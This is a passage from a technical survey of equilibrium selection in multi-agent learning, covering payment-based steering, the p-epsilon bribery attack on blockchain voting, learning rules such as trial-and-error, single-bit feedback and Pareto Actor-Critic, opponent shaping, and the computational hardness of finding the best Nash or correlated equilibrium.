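The speed in these results is encouraging, but the games were small and the designer knew them exactly. The experiments also don't test the theorems directly, because the settings the theory prescribes are too extreme to use. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed $P$ and adjusted the bonus according to how far the agents still were from the target. CFR+ solves games whose full structure is available, so its success is weak evidence about agents that learn by trial and error with neural networks.

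### Promises must be large and believable

The designer needs enough money to cover the payments even if they are rarely due. With 100 agents under the single-move rule, if one agent leaves the target, the designer owes $1+\alpha$ to each of the other 99. If that agent is faulty and never learns, the designer owes more than 99 in every round. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all agents have vanishing regret.

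Learners that keep exploring pose a milder version of the same problem. The log-linear learners from the first section, with β = 10, almost always hunt hares when there are no payments. If the designer makes a standing offer of 1 to a lone stag hunter, both play Stag about 85% of the time. But they never stop making mistakes, so the designer pays each hunter about 0.07 per round on average, indefinitely.

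Designers of blockchain voting systems know such promises as a form of attack. Some of these systems settle questions of fact by vote and reward participants who vote with the majority. The Ethereum Foundation's *p epsilon attack* (2015) describes an attacker who promises slightly more than this reward to anyone who votes for a false answer and loses. Voting for the false answer is then best whatever the others do, so the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. This is k-implementation with a harmful target. The mathematics of steering does not require a benevolent designer, and in the stag hunt, steering players to the worse equilibrium takes a smaller promise than steering them to the better one.

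The defences against this attack are also weaknesses of steering. One defence is to make voters in the minority risk losing a large deposit, so that the attacker has to promise more than the deposit and prove that the money is there. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, the attack is free if it succeeds but potentially catastrophic for the attacker if it fails. Some voters will never hear of the offer, and others will vote honestly regardless. A rival can also make a counter-offer, which gives the advantage to whoever can lock up more capital.

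Participants can also cooperate to collect the promised payment. The Ethereum Foundation considers a defence in which voters split their votes between the two answers at random, so that some of them can claim the bribe. The two-provider game has the same loophole. If both agents choose fast, agent 1 receives its own 3 plus the promised 10, and agent 2 receives 3. Their total is 16, compared with 10 if they split up as the designer intended. Agents that have a common owner or can pay each other would take the 16. The steering guarantee doesn't cover them, because agent 2 would be giving up a higher individual payoff in every round.

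Smaller promises close this loophole. To get the agents to split up, the designer needs to promise only 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, and with those amounts the agents can never jointly collect more than the 10 they get by splitting up. But the designer must know the payoffs to calculate the smallest promises that work, whereas a flat promise of 1 is enough for any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* gives a way to infer unknown payoffs from how learners respond to payments.

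Learners are in one respect easier to influence than the agents in *K-Implementation*, who have to believe a promise before they act on it. A learner that adjusts to what it earns needs no beliefs about the designer, so the designer can move it by paying reliably during the early rounds. Most payments also fall due in these rounds, so the designer needs the most cash at the start. Once both hunters play Stag, the promise could lapse and neither would have a reason to switch, but the designer would have to restore it if a disturbance sent them back to Hare.

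## Building learners that find good equilibria by themselves

If a designer writes a learning algorithm that leads to good equilibria by itself, nobody has to hand out policies, tax actions or keep money ready while the agents run. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives the example of a wind farm. Each turbine disturbs the wind that reaches the others, engineers understand these interactions poorly, and a turbine's own output may be its only source of information about the rest of the farm. The designer can still choose how each turbine responds to that output.

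### What simple learning rules cannot do

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if an agent's changes of strategy depend on its own payoff function and on what everyone is playing, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. The gradient learners in the stag hunt are uncoupled, and so are standard no-regret learners. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such rules cannot reach Nash equilibrium in general. They describe learning in continuous time by

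$$\dot x_i = F_i(x;\, u_i),$$

where $x$ contains every agent's current strategy and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff function.

The theorem concerns families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium. Dynamics are *Nash-convergent* for a family if play approaches the equilibrium of every game in it from every starting point. $F$ must also be smooth, and small disturbances at the equilibrium must die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game $\Gamma_0$ and prove that no uncoupled dynamics are Nash-convergent for any family that contains all games sufficiently close to $\Gamma_0$. The result holds whether or not agents try to raise their payoffs.

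One version of the proof uses three agents in a circle. Each has two actions and earns about 1 if its action differs from the next agent's. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. Agent 1's coin has to be fair because agent 3 earns more by mismatching it, so any bias would give agent 3 a better action. Now change agent 3's payoffs slightly, so that in equilibrium agent 1 must stay at a probability of 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. An uncoupled rule for agent 1 does not depend on agent 3's payoffs, so agent 1 must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where it should return to 0.5. The same holds for the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own drift. This means the diagonal of the system's Jacobian matrix is zero, so the matrix's eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires them all to have negative real parts, which is then impossible.

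Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules converge in some special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, where all incentives follow a single shared function. The stag hunt is a potential game, so its learners reach an equilibrium, though usually the wrong one. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which coordination has to come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

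The proof also relies on agents that adjust smoothly and remember only the current strategies. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that random experiments and a memory of two periods are enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent randomises, whenever the game has one. In this procedure, an agent repeats its action if the last two periods were identical and the action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The search stops at the first equilibrium that is played two periods in a row. In the stag hunt, it ends at Stag half the time and Hare half the time, which is better than the gradient learners do, but the procedure takes no account of welfare.

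### Moods and random search

H. Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning, published in 2009, gives each agent a "mood" that determines how widely it searches. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, adapted it to favour good equilibria. Their agents see only their own actions and payoffs. Each one remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it expects from that action, and behaves as follows:

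- A *content* agent plays its benchmark action, but with a small probability ε it tries another. If the trial earns more, the agent adopts it with probability $\varepsilon^{G(\Delta u)}$, where $G$ falls as the gain $\Delta u$ grows.
- If a content agent's payoff stays below its benchmark for two periods in a row without any experiment of its own, it becomes *discontent*. If the payoff stays above the benchmark for two periods, the agent raises the benchmark.
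- A *discontent* agent tries a random action every period. It settles on the current one with probability $\varepsilon^{F(u)}$, where $F$ falls as the payoff $u$ grows.

Leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments, which has a probability of the order of $\varepsilon^2$ however good or bad the equilibrium is. One agent's random search then upsets the others until all are discontent. They settle on a joint action $a$ with a probability of the order of

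$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{F(u_i(a))} = \varepsilon^{\sum_i F(u_i(a))} .$$

$F$ is linear, so this probability is highest where the payoffs have the largest sum. All equilibria are equally hard to leave, and the best one is the easiest to enter. Pradelski and Young prove that as ε shrinks, the agents spend nearly all their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff, if the game has one. They never settle permanently, so this does not contradict the 2003 theorem.

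Agents that learn this way can take a very long time to leave a worse equilibrium. In Pradelski and Young's worked example, two agents earn 50 each at the better equilibrium and 40 each at the risk-dominant one. With their choice of $F$, discontent agents enter the better equilibrium with probability on the order of $\varepsilon^{0.10}$ and the other with probability on the order of $\varepsilon^{0.12}$. To spend ten times as long at the better equilibrium as at the other, the agents need an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-50}$, and leaving the worse one then takes on the order of $10^{100}$ periods. With the steepest $F$ that the theorem allows for this game, $\varepsilon$ can be about $10^{-8}$, and leaving takes about $10^{16}$ periods.

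Marden and colleagues use a simpler rule with only two moods, content and discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and any change in an agent's action or payoff makes it discontent unless it accepts the new situation, which it does with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is its new payoff. In the long run, this rule selects the joint action with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. It would choose the plan in which three of the four cars cross, even though the black car would do better by deviating. Content agents must experiment with probability only $\varepsilon^c$, where $c$ exceeds the number of agents. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each agent would experiment less than once in 10,000 periods with two agents and less than once in $10^{14}$ with seven.

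Both theorems also require *interdependence*, meaning that any group of agents that leaves someone out can change the payoff of at least one agent outside it. The stag hunt used here fails this condition, because a hare hunter earns 0.75 whatever its partner does. Under Marden and colleagues' rule, one experiment can break up joint Stag, since the partner's payoff drops to 0. Breaking up joint Hare takes two experiments close together, because one hunter's experiment doesn't change the other's payoff. The rule therefore favours Hare. If a hare were worth 0.74 when both hunters chase hares and 0.75 otherwise, the condition would hold and the rule would select Stag.

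### From one-shot games to Markov games

These rules apply to a single payoff table. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends them to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. A *critic* estimates $Q_{i,h}(s,a)$, agent $i$'s expected total reward from step $h$ onwards if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies. For each state and step, these values form a payoff table, and an *actor* applies the chosen rule to it.

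The tables keep changing while the agents learn, except at the last step, where the table contains only immediate rewards. That table is fixed, so the one-shot theorem applies to it. The average value of play at the last step therefore converges, so the table for the step before it also converges, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. With Pradelski and Young's rule, the agents reach the best of the equilibria that hold from every state, so their play does not depend on threats that no agent would carry out.

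The test was a stag hunt in which both agents had to choose Stag twice in a row to earn 3.75 each, while two hare hunters earned 1 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learners concentrated on Hare, while learners using Marden and colleagues' rule concentrated on Stag. A designer can therefore change the outcome by replacing one component of the algorithm. But the agents must observe each other's actions and store a value for every joint action, and interdependence must hold in every state. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the algorithm is slow because the rules it builds on are slow.

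### One bit per agent

Agents without communication can affect each other only through payoffs, which is why the earlier rules need interdependence. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each agent broadcast one bit at a time instead. Learning proceeds in phases of $K$ steps:

1. Each agent picks one of its deterministic policies at random and follows it for the whole phase. It occasionally tries other actions, to learn what they would earn.
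2. At the end, it estimates its payoff $U_i$ under the joint policy π and the payoff of its best reply.
3. If $U_i$ is more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ below the best reply, the agent sends 0, for "discontent". Otherwise it sends 1, for "content", with probability $\xi^{\,w_i(C_i - g_i(U_i))}$, and 0 the rest of the time.
4. If everyone sent 1, each agent adds one to its count for the policy it was following.

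After enough phases, each agent commits to the policy with its highest count. All agents observe the state, but they never see each other's actions or rewards.

In the formula, ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share. The weight $w_i$ and the increasing function $g_i$ determine how agent $i$'s payoff enters social welfare, $W(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\, g_i(U_i(\pi))$. The constant $C_i$ must be at least as large as $g_i(U_i)$ can get, so the exponent is never negative. A higher payoff gives a smaller exponent and a greater chance of sending 1.

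The agents randomise independently, so the probability that all of them send 1 is a product. If π is an equilibrium within the tolerances,

$$\Pr(\text{all content}\mid\pi) = \prod_i \xi^{\,w_i(C_i-g_i(U_i(\pi)))} = \xi^{\,C-W(\pi)}, \qquad C=\sum_i w_iC_i .$$

If π is not an equilibrium, at least one agent sends 0 and the probability is zero. Since the agents try all joint policies equally often, Bayes' rule gives the share of unanimous phases in which they were playing π:

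$$\mu(\pi)=\frac{\xi^{\,C-W(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}\xi^{\,C-W(\pi')}}=\frac{e^{\beta W(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{\beta W(\pi')}},\qquad \beta=-\ln\xi ,$$

where the sums run over the equilibria. The best equilibrium always has the largest share, and a smaller ξ makes it larger. No agent has computed social welfare at any point. Adding up payoffs in the exponent is a consequence of multiplying probabilities.

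In the stag hunt with ξ = 0.01, weights of 1, untransformed payoffs, and $C_i=1$ (so $C=2$), joint Stag has welfare 2 and joint Hare has welfare 1.5.

| Joint action | Chance that both send 1 | Share of unanimous phases |
|---|---|---|
| Both play Stag | $0.01^{0}=1$ | 91% |
| Both play Hare | $0.01^{0.5}=0.1$ | 9% |
| One of each | 0 | 0% |

The probability that the hunters end up at Stag is higher than 91%, because they commit only after counting endorsements over many phases. If their estimates are accurate, the probability that Hare has at least as many endorsements as Stag is below 1% after 40 phases and below one in 100,000 after 100. This calculation doesn't assume interdependence, so the rule works in the stag hunt, where Marden and colleagues' rule fails.

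The constant $C$ cancels out of the shares but affects the speed. A designer who knew only that payoffs were below 2 would set $C_i=2$. Stag would still get 91% of the unanimous phases, but those phases would be 10,000 times rarer.

Kiremitci and colleagues measure performance by the welfare lost compared with always playing the best equilibrium $\pi^*$. They call this regret, though it differs from the regret of a single learner:

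$$R_T = T\,W(\pi^*)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}W(\pi_t),\qquad \mathbb E[R_T]\le c_1+c_2\log T+c_3\,\rho\,T .$$

Here ρ is the rate at which agents try other actions within a phase. The logarithmic term comes from the exploration phases and the small remaining chance of committing to the wrong policy. The last term grows with $T$ because the agents evaluate each joint policy while their partners are also experimenting, so they may pick the best equilibrium of a slightly different game. A smaller ρ reduces this loss but requires longer phases.

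The guarantee assumes accurate estimates, a single best equilibrium and a ξ small enough for that equilibrium to outweigh all the others combined. In the stag hunt, any ξ below 0.25 is small enough. If no equilibrium outweighs the others combined, agents that count only their own policies could combine parts of different equilibria.

The bound is worse than its logarithm makes it look, because $c_2$ grows at least with the square of the number of joint policies. In the main test, three agents, each with three actions in each of three states, had 19,683 joint policies. Kiremitci and colleagues generated games in which the best equilibrium was not the joint policy with the highest welfare, then ran a million phases of 250 steps. Average welfare over 50 runs rose towards that of the best equilibrium. A variant that mixes exploration with normal operation, so that agents need not wait until the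 end to benefit, improved more gradually.

Broadcasting to everyone may be impossible over a large area. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) therefore lets agents in one-shot games pass on time-stamped tables of recent bits to their neighbours. Kiremitci and Sayin tested this method on a randomly generated game with seven agents, three actions per agent and three pure equilibria. Each run lasted a million phases of 250 rounds. Most pairs of agents had no direct link, and each existing link failed in 10% of phases.

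Over 50 runs, agents with tables covering five phases did nearly as well as agents with perfect communication. With three phases, which was sometimes too short for a bit to cross the network, learning was slower and more variable but still approached the best equilibrium. The seven-agent game has only 2,187 joint actions, so the agents tried each about 457 times on average. Together they search exhaustively, without any single agent having to manage the search. This is feasible in a simulator, but machines playing one round per second would need almost eight years.

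### Optimism about the other agents

A designer who can train the agents together before releasing them has a faster option. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) considers *no-conflict games*, in which the same joint policies are best for every agent. The stag hunt is one, since both hunters do best when both play Stag. In such a game, an agent can reasonably assume that the others will do what is best for it, because that is also best for them.

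Pareto Actor-Critic builds this assumption into the update. The critic learns a value $Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ for every combination of actions. For each of its own actions $a_i$, the agent looks up the most favourable response,

$$a_{-i}^{+}=\arg\max_{a_{-i}}Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

and adjusts the parameters $\phi_i$ of its policy to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\phi_i)=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,\big(Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}^{+})-V_i(s)\big)\Big].$$

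Here $o_i$ is what the agent has observed and $V_i(s)$ is a baseline that reduces noise. An ordinary actor-critic uses the others' actual actions in place of $a_{-i}^{+}$, so a random partner pushes it towards Hare. Pareto Actor-Critic assigns Stag a value of 1 and Hare a value of 0.75 whatever the partner does, so both hunters move towards Stag from any starting point.

Christianos and colleagues tested it on all 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two players, two actions and strictly ranked outcomes. Only six of these games have more than one equilibrium, so only those six test whether a learner chooses the best one. The method found the best equilibrium in all 21 games in each of five runs. Two standard methods did not consistently find it in three of the games, all of which resemble the stag hunt.

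Harder tests added penalties for failed coordination. In one, two agents must collect food together and lose 0.6 for each failed attempt. Pareto Actor-Critic and an approximate version of it scored well above zero, but the seven other methods did not. In another, agents must push a boulder together and are penalized for pushing alone. Pareto Actor-Critic scored below zero for the first half of training because its agents kept trying the risky joint action, and then it overtook every other method.

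The assumption can also make the critic too optimistic. In the food task, values based only on imagined responses rose far above what the agents earned, and performance suffered. Christianos and colleagues corrected this by using real rewards for about the next five steps before switching to the optimistic estimate.

During training, the critic needs every agent's observations and actions, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. The number of responses to compare grows exponentially with the number of agents. The approximate version avoids this growth by considering agents in pairs, but it works only when all agents share one reward, and it missed the best equilibrium in a game where success required three agents at once.

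Outside no-conflict games, this optimism can make agents worse off. In the two-provider game from the previous section, each agent would assume that the other will take the slow provider, so both would choose the fast one and do worse than in either split. The single-bit rule works better in this game because both agents count the same unanimous phases and so settle on whichever split is ahead.

### Anticipating how the other agent learns

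*Opponent shaping* replaces optimism with a prediction of how the partner will learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2017. A LOLA agent assumes its partner is about to take a gradient step and accounts for how its own policy will influence that step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary gradient learners end up defecting, two LOLA agents often learned to cooperate and to punish defection.

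In the stag hunt, suppose the hunters play Stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first hunter's ordinary gradient is $q-0.75$. LOLA adds the partner's expected step size η, times the effect of the partner's policy on the first hunter's payoff, which is $p$, times the effect of the first hunter's policy on the partner's gradient, which is 1. The total is

$$q-0.75+\eta\,p .$$

With η = 0.5, two LOLA hunters reach Stag if $p+q>1$, which covers half of all starting points instead of one eighth. But if both start by always playing Hare, the extra term is zero and they keep playing Hare, because a hunter who never plays Stag gains nothing from a partner who does.

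LOLA uses the partner's payoff function, which the agent must know or estimate, so it is not uncoupled. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. In 2019, Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed that two LOLA agents can end up worse off because each updates as if the other will yield, and they proposed a more stable version.

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues dropped the explicit model of the partner by training an agent over the partner's whole course of learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agent cooperated with copies of itself but learned to extort simpler learners. In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues got sequence models to cooperate by training them against a varied mix of partners, without built-in assumptions about how partners learn. These methods train the shaping agent to raise its own payoff, so the equilibrium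 they favour depends on who is shaping whose learning.

### Will every owner install the rule?

All of these methods rely on the designer to build the learning rule into the agents, which works well if the designer owns them all, as with a wind farm or a fleet of robots. Pradelski and Young point out that an engineer can build in their rule, and they do not claim that it describes how people or animals behave. When the agents have different owners, however, an owner may prefer another algorithm.

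Once agents have learned a Nash equilibrium, no owner has a reason to replace its agent's policy, so the risk that owners will abandon the learning rule exists only during learning. This holds for Pradelski and Young's rule and for the single-bit rule with small tolerances, but not for Marden and colleagues' rule, which may select an outcome that some owner wants to leave.

During learning, an owner can try to influence which equilibrium the group selects. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, an agent whose payoffs are on a larger scale counts for more. Kiremitci and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the single-bit rule, where an agent that secretly uses a smaller ξ increases its own weight in social welfare.

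In the two-provider game with $C_i=6$ and ξ = 0.01, the two splits, worth 6 and 4 or 4 and 6, are equally good, so each should account for half of the unanimous phases. If agent 1 uses ξ = 0.0001 instead, its weight doubles, and its preferred split becomes 10,000 times as common among those phases as the other. If agent 2 does the same, the two splits become equally common again, but unanimous phases become 10,000 times rarer than when both agents were honest. An agent could also send 0 at every equilibrium except its favourite, and the others could not distinguish this from honest discontent.

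In a no-conflict game, owners have no such motive because they all want the same outcome. They may still fear being the only one to install the rule. A hunter that adopts Pareto Actor-Critic earns 0 instead of 0.75 whenever its partner hunts hares. If the partner is an ordinary learner, this loss is temporary, because the adopter's shift to Stag leads the partner to switch too, as a shielded hunter's can. If the partner never learns, the adopter keeps losing 0.75 per round until its owner replaces it.

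A platform could require every agent to run an approved learning algorithm. It would then need to inspect the agents' code or detect false signals, and the requirement would change the rules of the game as well as the learners.

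## Which equilibrium is best, and can it be computed?

A platform owner who prescribes a learning rule does not have to specify which equilibrium they want. The other three approaches need a target: a set of policies to hand out, a formula for the new rules to enforce, or an equilibrium to pay for. The designer therefore has to decide what makes one equilibrium better than another, which is a value judgement, and then find the best one, which can be computationally infeasible even with two agents.

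### The sum, the product and the minimum

Suppose a game has two equilibria. One pays the agents 10 and 1, and the other pays them 5 each.

| Welfare function | Equilibrium (10, 1) | Equilibrium (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 |
| Product | 10 | 25 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 |

Maximizing the sum of the agents' payoffs selects the first equilibrium, while maximizing the product or the minimum selects the second. The sum ignores how the payoffs are divided, the minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's payoff, and the product is a compromise between the two.

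The answer also depends on how the designer measures payoffs. Doubling all of agent 2's payoffs turns the equilibria into (10, 2) and (5, 10), and the second now has the higher sum. Such a change of unit doesn't affect which equilibrium has the higher product, but moving the zero point can. Adding 4 to all of agent 2's original payoffs gives (10, 5) and (5, 9), and the first now has the higher product. Neither change affects the agents' incentives, so the game has the same equilibria throughout.

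Satisfaction probabilities remove this ambiguity, but choosing how to combine them across agents is still a value judgement. Suppose that in one plan two of four agents always succeed and the others never do, while in another each agent succeeds 45% of the time. The average, which HighNashSearch uses, ranks the first plan higher, at 0.5 to 0.45. The product and the minimum both rank the second plan higher, because they give the first a score of 0.

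Learning rules contain the same judgement, but less visibly. Pradelski and Young's rule favours the largest sum of payoffs, and the single-bit rule favours the largest product if its designer takes logarithms of the payoffs.

### The best Nash equilibrium

Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-agent payoff table is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but every known general method can take exponentially long to find it. Finding the best equilibrium is harder still. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-agent game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given welfare.

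Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) showed in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that the best equilibrium is also hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of its welfare. This holds even for symmetric two-agent games, whether the goal is to maximize the sum of the agents' payoffs or the worse-off agent's payoff.

Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The formula has $n$ variables and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and an assignment of true and false satisfies it if every clause contains at least one true literal. (A literal is a variable or its negation.) Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard NP-complete problem. In the game, each agent names a literal, a variable or a clause, or plays a fallback action $f$:

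- Two literals that do not contradict each other pay both agents $n-1$.
- An agent that names a variable gets 0 if the other's literal concerns that variable, and $n$ if it concerns another.
- An agent that names a clause gets 0 if the other's literal appears in it, and $n$ if it does not.
- An agent that plays $f$ gets $n-1$, unless the other also plays $f$, in which case both get a tiny amount ε. Any other action against $f$ gets 0.

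All remaining cases pay $n-4$.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, it is an equilibrium for both agents to pick uniformly at random among its $n$ true literals, because neither gains by deviating. Each earns $n-1$. An agent who named a variable instead would earn 0 with probability $1/n$ and $n$ otherwise, which also averages $n-1$. Naming a clause would average at most $n-1$, because every clause contains at least one of the true literals. If the assignment left some clause unsatisfied, an agent could always earn $n$ by naming that clause, so picking among the true literals would not be an equilibrium.

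Conitzer and Sandholm show that the only other equilibrium is for both agents to play $f$. With four variables and ε = 0.001, the best equilibrium has welfare 6 if the formula can be satisfied and 0.002 if it cannot. An algorithm that guaranteed 1% of the best welfare would find an equilibrium with welfare of at least 0.06 in the first case, so it would solve the satisfiability problem.

The same game shows that deciding whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, so a designer may be unable to tell whether there is a selection problem at all. For three or more agents, *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) cites proofs that questions of this kind are complete for the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class is at least as hard as NP.

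### Accepting a small incentive to deviate

Conitzer and Sandholm's result concerns exact equilibria, but most designers would accept an ε-Nash equilibrium, which helps somewhat. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave an algorithm for approximate equilibria whose running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$ for $n$ actions per agent. This is much faster growth than polynomial but much slower than exponential. For 1,000 actions, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

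Hazan and Krauthgamer (2011), in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, give evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely if the approximate equilibrium must also have near-best welfare. They show by reduction that such an algorithm could also find a *planted clique*, a small group of nodes, all linked to one another, hidden in a graph where every other pair of nodes is linked with probability one half. Known fast algorithms need a group of about $\sqrt n$ nodes, or 1,000 in a graph of a million. The reduction needs only a small multiple of $\log n$, where $\log n$ is about 20 for the same graph.

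The problem remains hard even if the designer accepts much lower welfare. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and prove that, for any constant $\eta > 0$, finding an approximate equilibrium worth more than $\eta$ is as hard as finding a planted clique, even when the best equilibrium is worth $1-\eta$. For example, the result applies to a designer who would settle for 0.1 when 0.9 is available. The 2003 algorithm may also be close to the fastest possible, because Braverman, Ko and Weinstein prove in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* that a substantially faster method would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time.

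### Why correlation makes the problem easier

All these results assume that the agents randomise independently. If the designer can send private recommendations, the best equilibrium of a payoff table is the solution to a linear program, and computers solve linear programs in polynomial time. The unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ of recommending each joint action:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\sum_i u_i(a)$$

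subject to

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a'_i,a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for all } i,\ a_i,\ a'_i .$$

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Each incentive constraint means that an agent told to play $a_i$ cannot gain by playing $a'_i$ instead. For a Nash equilibrium, σ must also be a product of separate distributions, one per agent, which is not a linear condition. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is always a correlated equilibrium, but the same property usually fails for Nash equilibria.

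The game of Chicken illustrates the program. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The entries are the payoffs of driver 1 and driver 2.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 keeps going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other keeps going, and welfare is 9. In the third, each driver swerves with probability $2/3$. Each then earns $14/3$ on average whichever action it takes, so welfare is about 9.33, the highest of any Nash equilibrium.

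Now let the designer recommend "both swerve" with probability $x$, "only driver 1 swerves" with probability $y$, "only driver 2 swerves" with probability $y'$, and "both keep going" with probability $z$. A driver told to swerve gains 1 by disobeying if the other swerves too, and loses 2 otherwise. A driver told to keep going loses 1 by swerving if the other swerves, and gains 2 otherwise. The constraints are therefore

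$$x\le 2y,\qquad x\le 2y',\qquad 2z\le y,\qquad 2z\le y' .$$

Welfare is $12x+9(y+y')$. A crash adds nothing to welfare and relaxes no constraint, so $z=0$. The first two constraints give $x\le y+y'=1-x$, so $x$ can be at most $1/2$. The best choice is $x=1/2$ and $y=y'=1/4$, with welfare $6+4.5=10.5$. A driver told to swerve infers that the other will also swerve with probability $2/3$, so it is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If the designer recommended "both swerve" any more often, a driver told to swerve would gain by disobeying.

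Each driver earns 5.25 on average, so maximising the product or the minimum of these averages gives the same solution as maximising their sum. When the solutions differ, the designer can maximise the product or the minimum almost as easily as the sum. Maximising the minimum adds one variable to the linear program, and maximising the product becomes a concave problem after taking logarithms.

The efficiency of the linear program does not automatically carry over to independent learners. Over $T$ rounds, learning produces an average of $T$ joint strategies, in each of which the agents randomise independently. When $T=1$, a coarse correlated equilibrium of this form is a Nash equilibrium. When each agent has $n$ actions, a weighted average of $n$ such strategies can represent any joint distribution, so the linear program applies. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides,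 Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) proves that finding a near-best equilibrium remains NP-hard for $T$ as large as $n^{0.99}$, which is close to that threshold of $n$.

Unless P = NP, efficient learners therefore cannot guarantee reaching a near-best equilibrium in many fewer than $n$ rounds, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully. This restriction is mild in practice, since an agent needs $n$ rounds just to try each of its actions once.

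### Where the ease ends

The linear program has one unknown for every joint action. If two firms each choose from 100 possible prices, there are 10,000 unknowns, which is a manageable number. If forty robots each choose between two actions, there are about 1.1 trillion.

Games with many agents often have short descriptions. In a traffic game, for example, a driver's delay depends only on how many others use the same roads. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden proved that finding the exact best correlated equilibrium is still NP-hard in many of these games, including traffic-like congestion games. Barman and Ligett (2015) show in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that in games with short descriptions, it can be NP-hard even to find any coarse correlated equilibrium better than the worst one. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding near-best approximate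 correlated equilibria in *aggregative games*, where an agent's payoff depends on its own action and a summary of all agents' actions, such as total demand.

In games with several moves and hidden information, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard if the designer sends recommendations during play but must not pass one agent's secrets to another. The designer can then advise each agent using only what that agent may know, as if the designer had forgotten its dealings with the others. If the agents instead report what they know to the designer, who can remember and use all of it, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, attribute the difference to the designer's memory.

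A one-state Markov game is a payoff table, so finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard in Markov games as in payoff tables. With more states, even coarse correlated equilibria become hard to find if the policies must be *stationary*, meaning that they depend only on the current state, not on the time or past play. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding any such equilibrium, to within a fixed error, is PPAD-hard with two agents and a discount factor of one half. Their proof uses turn-based games, where only one agent acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate and a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium.

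*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even when agents do not take turns. It is PPAD-complete even when one agent controls all movement between states, both agents affect the rewards, and each has only two actions. This result applies at a fixed error if the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state. If the conditions need to hold only on average over starting states, the fixed-error result depends on a further conjecture.

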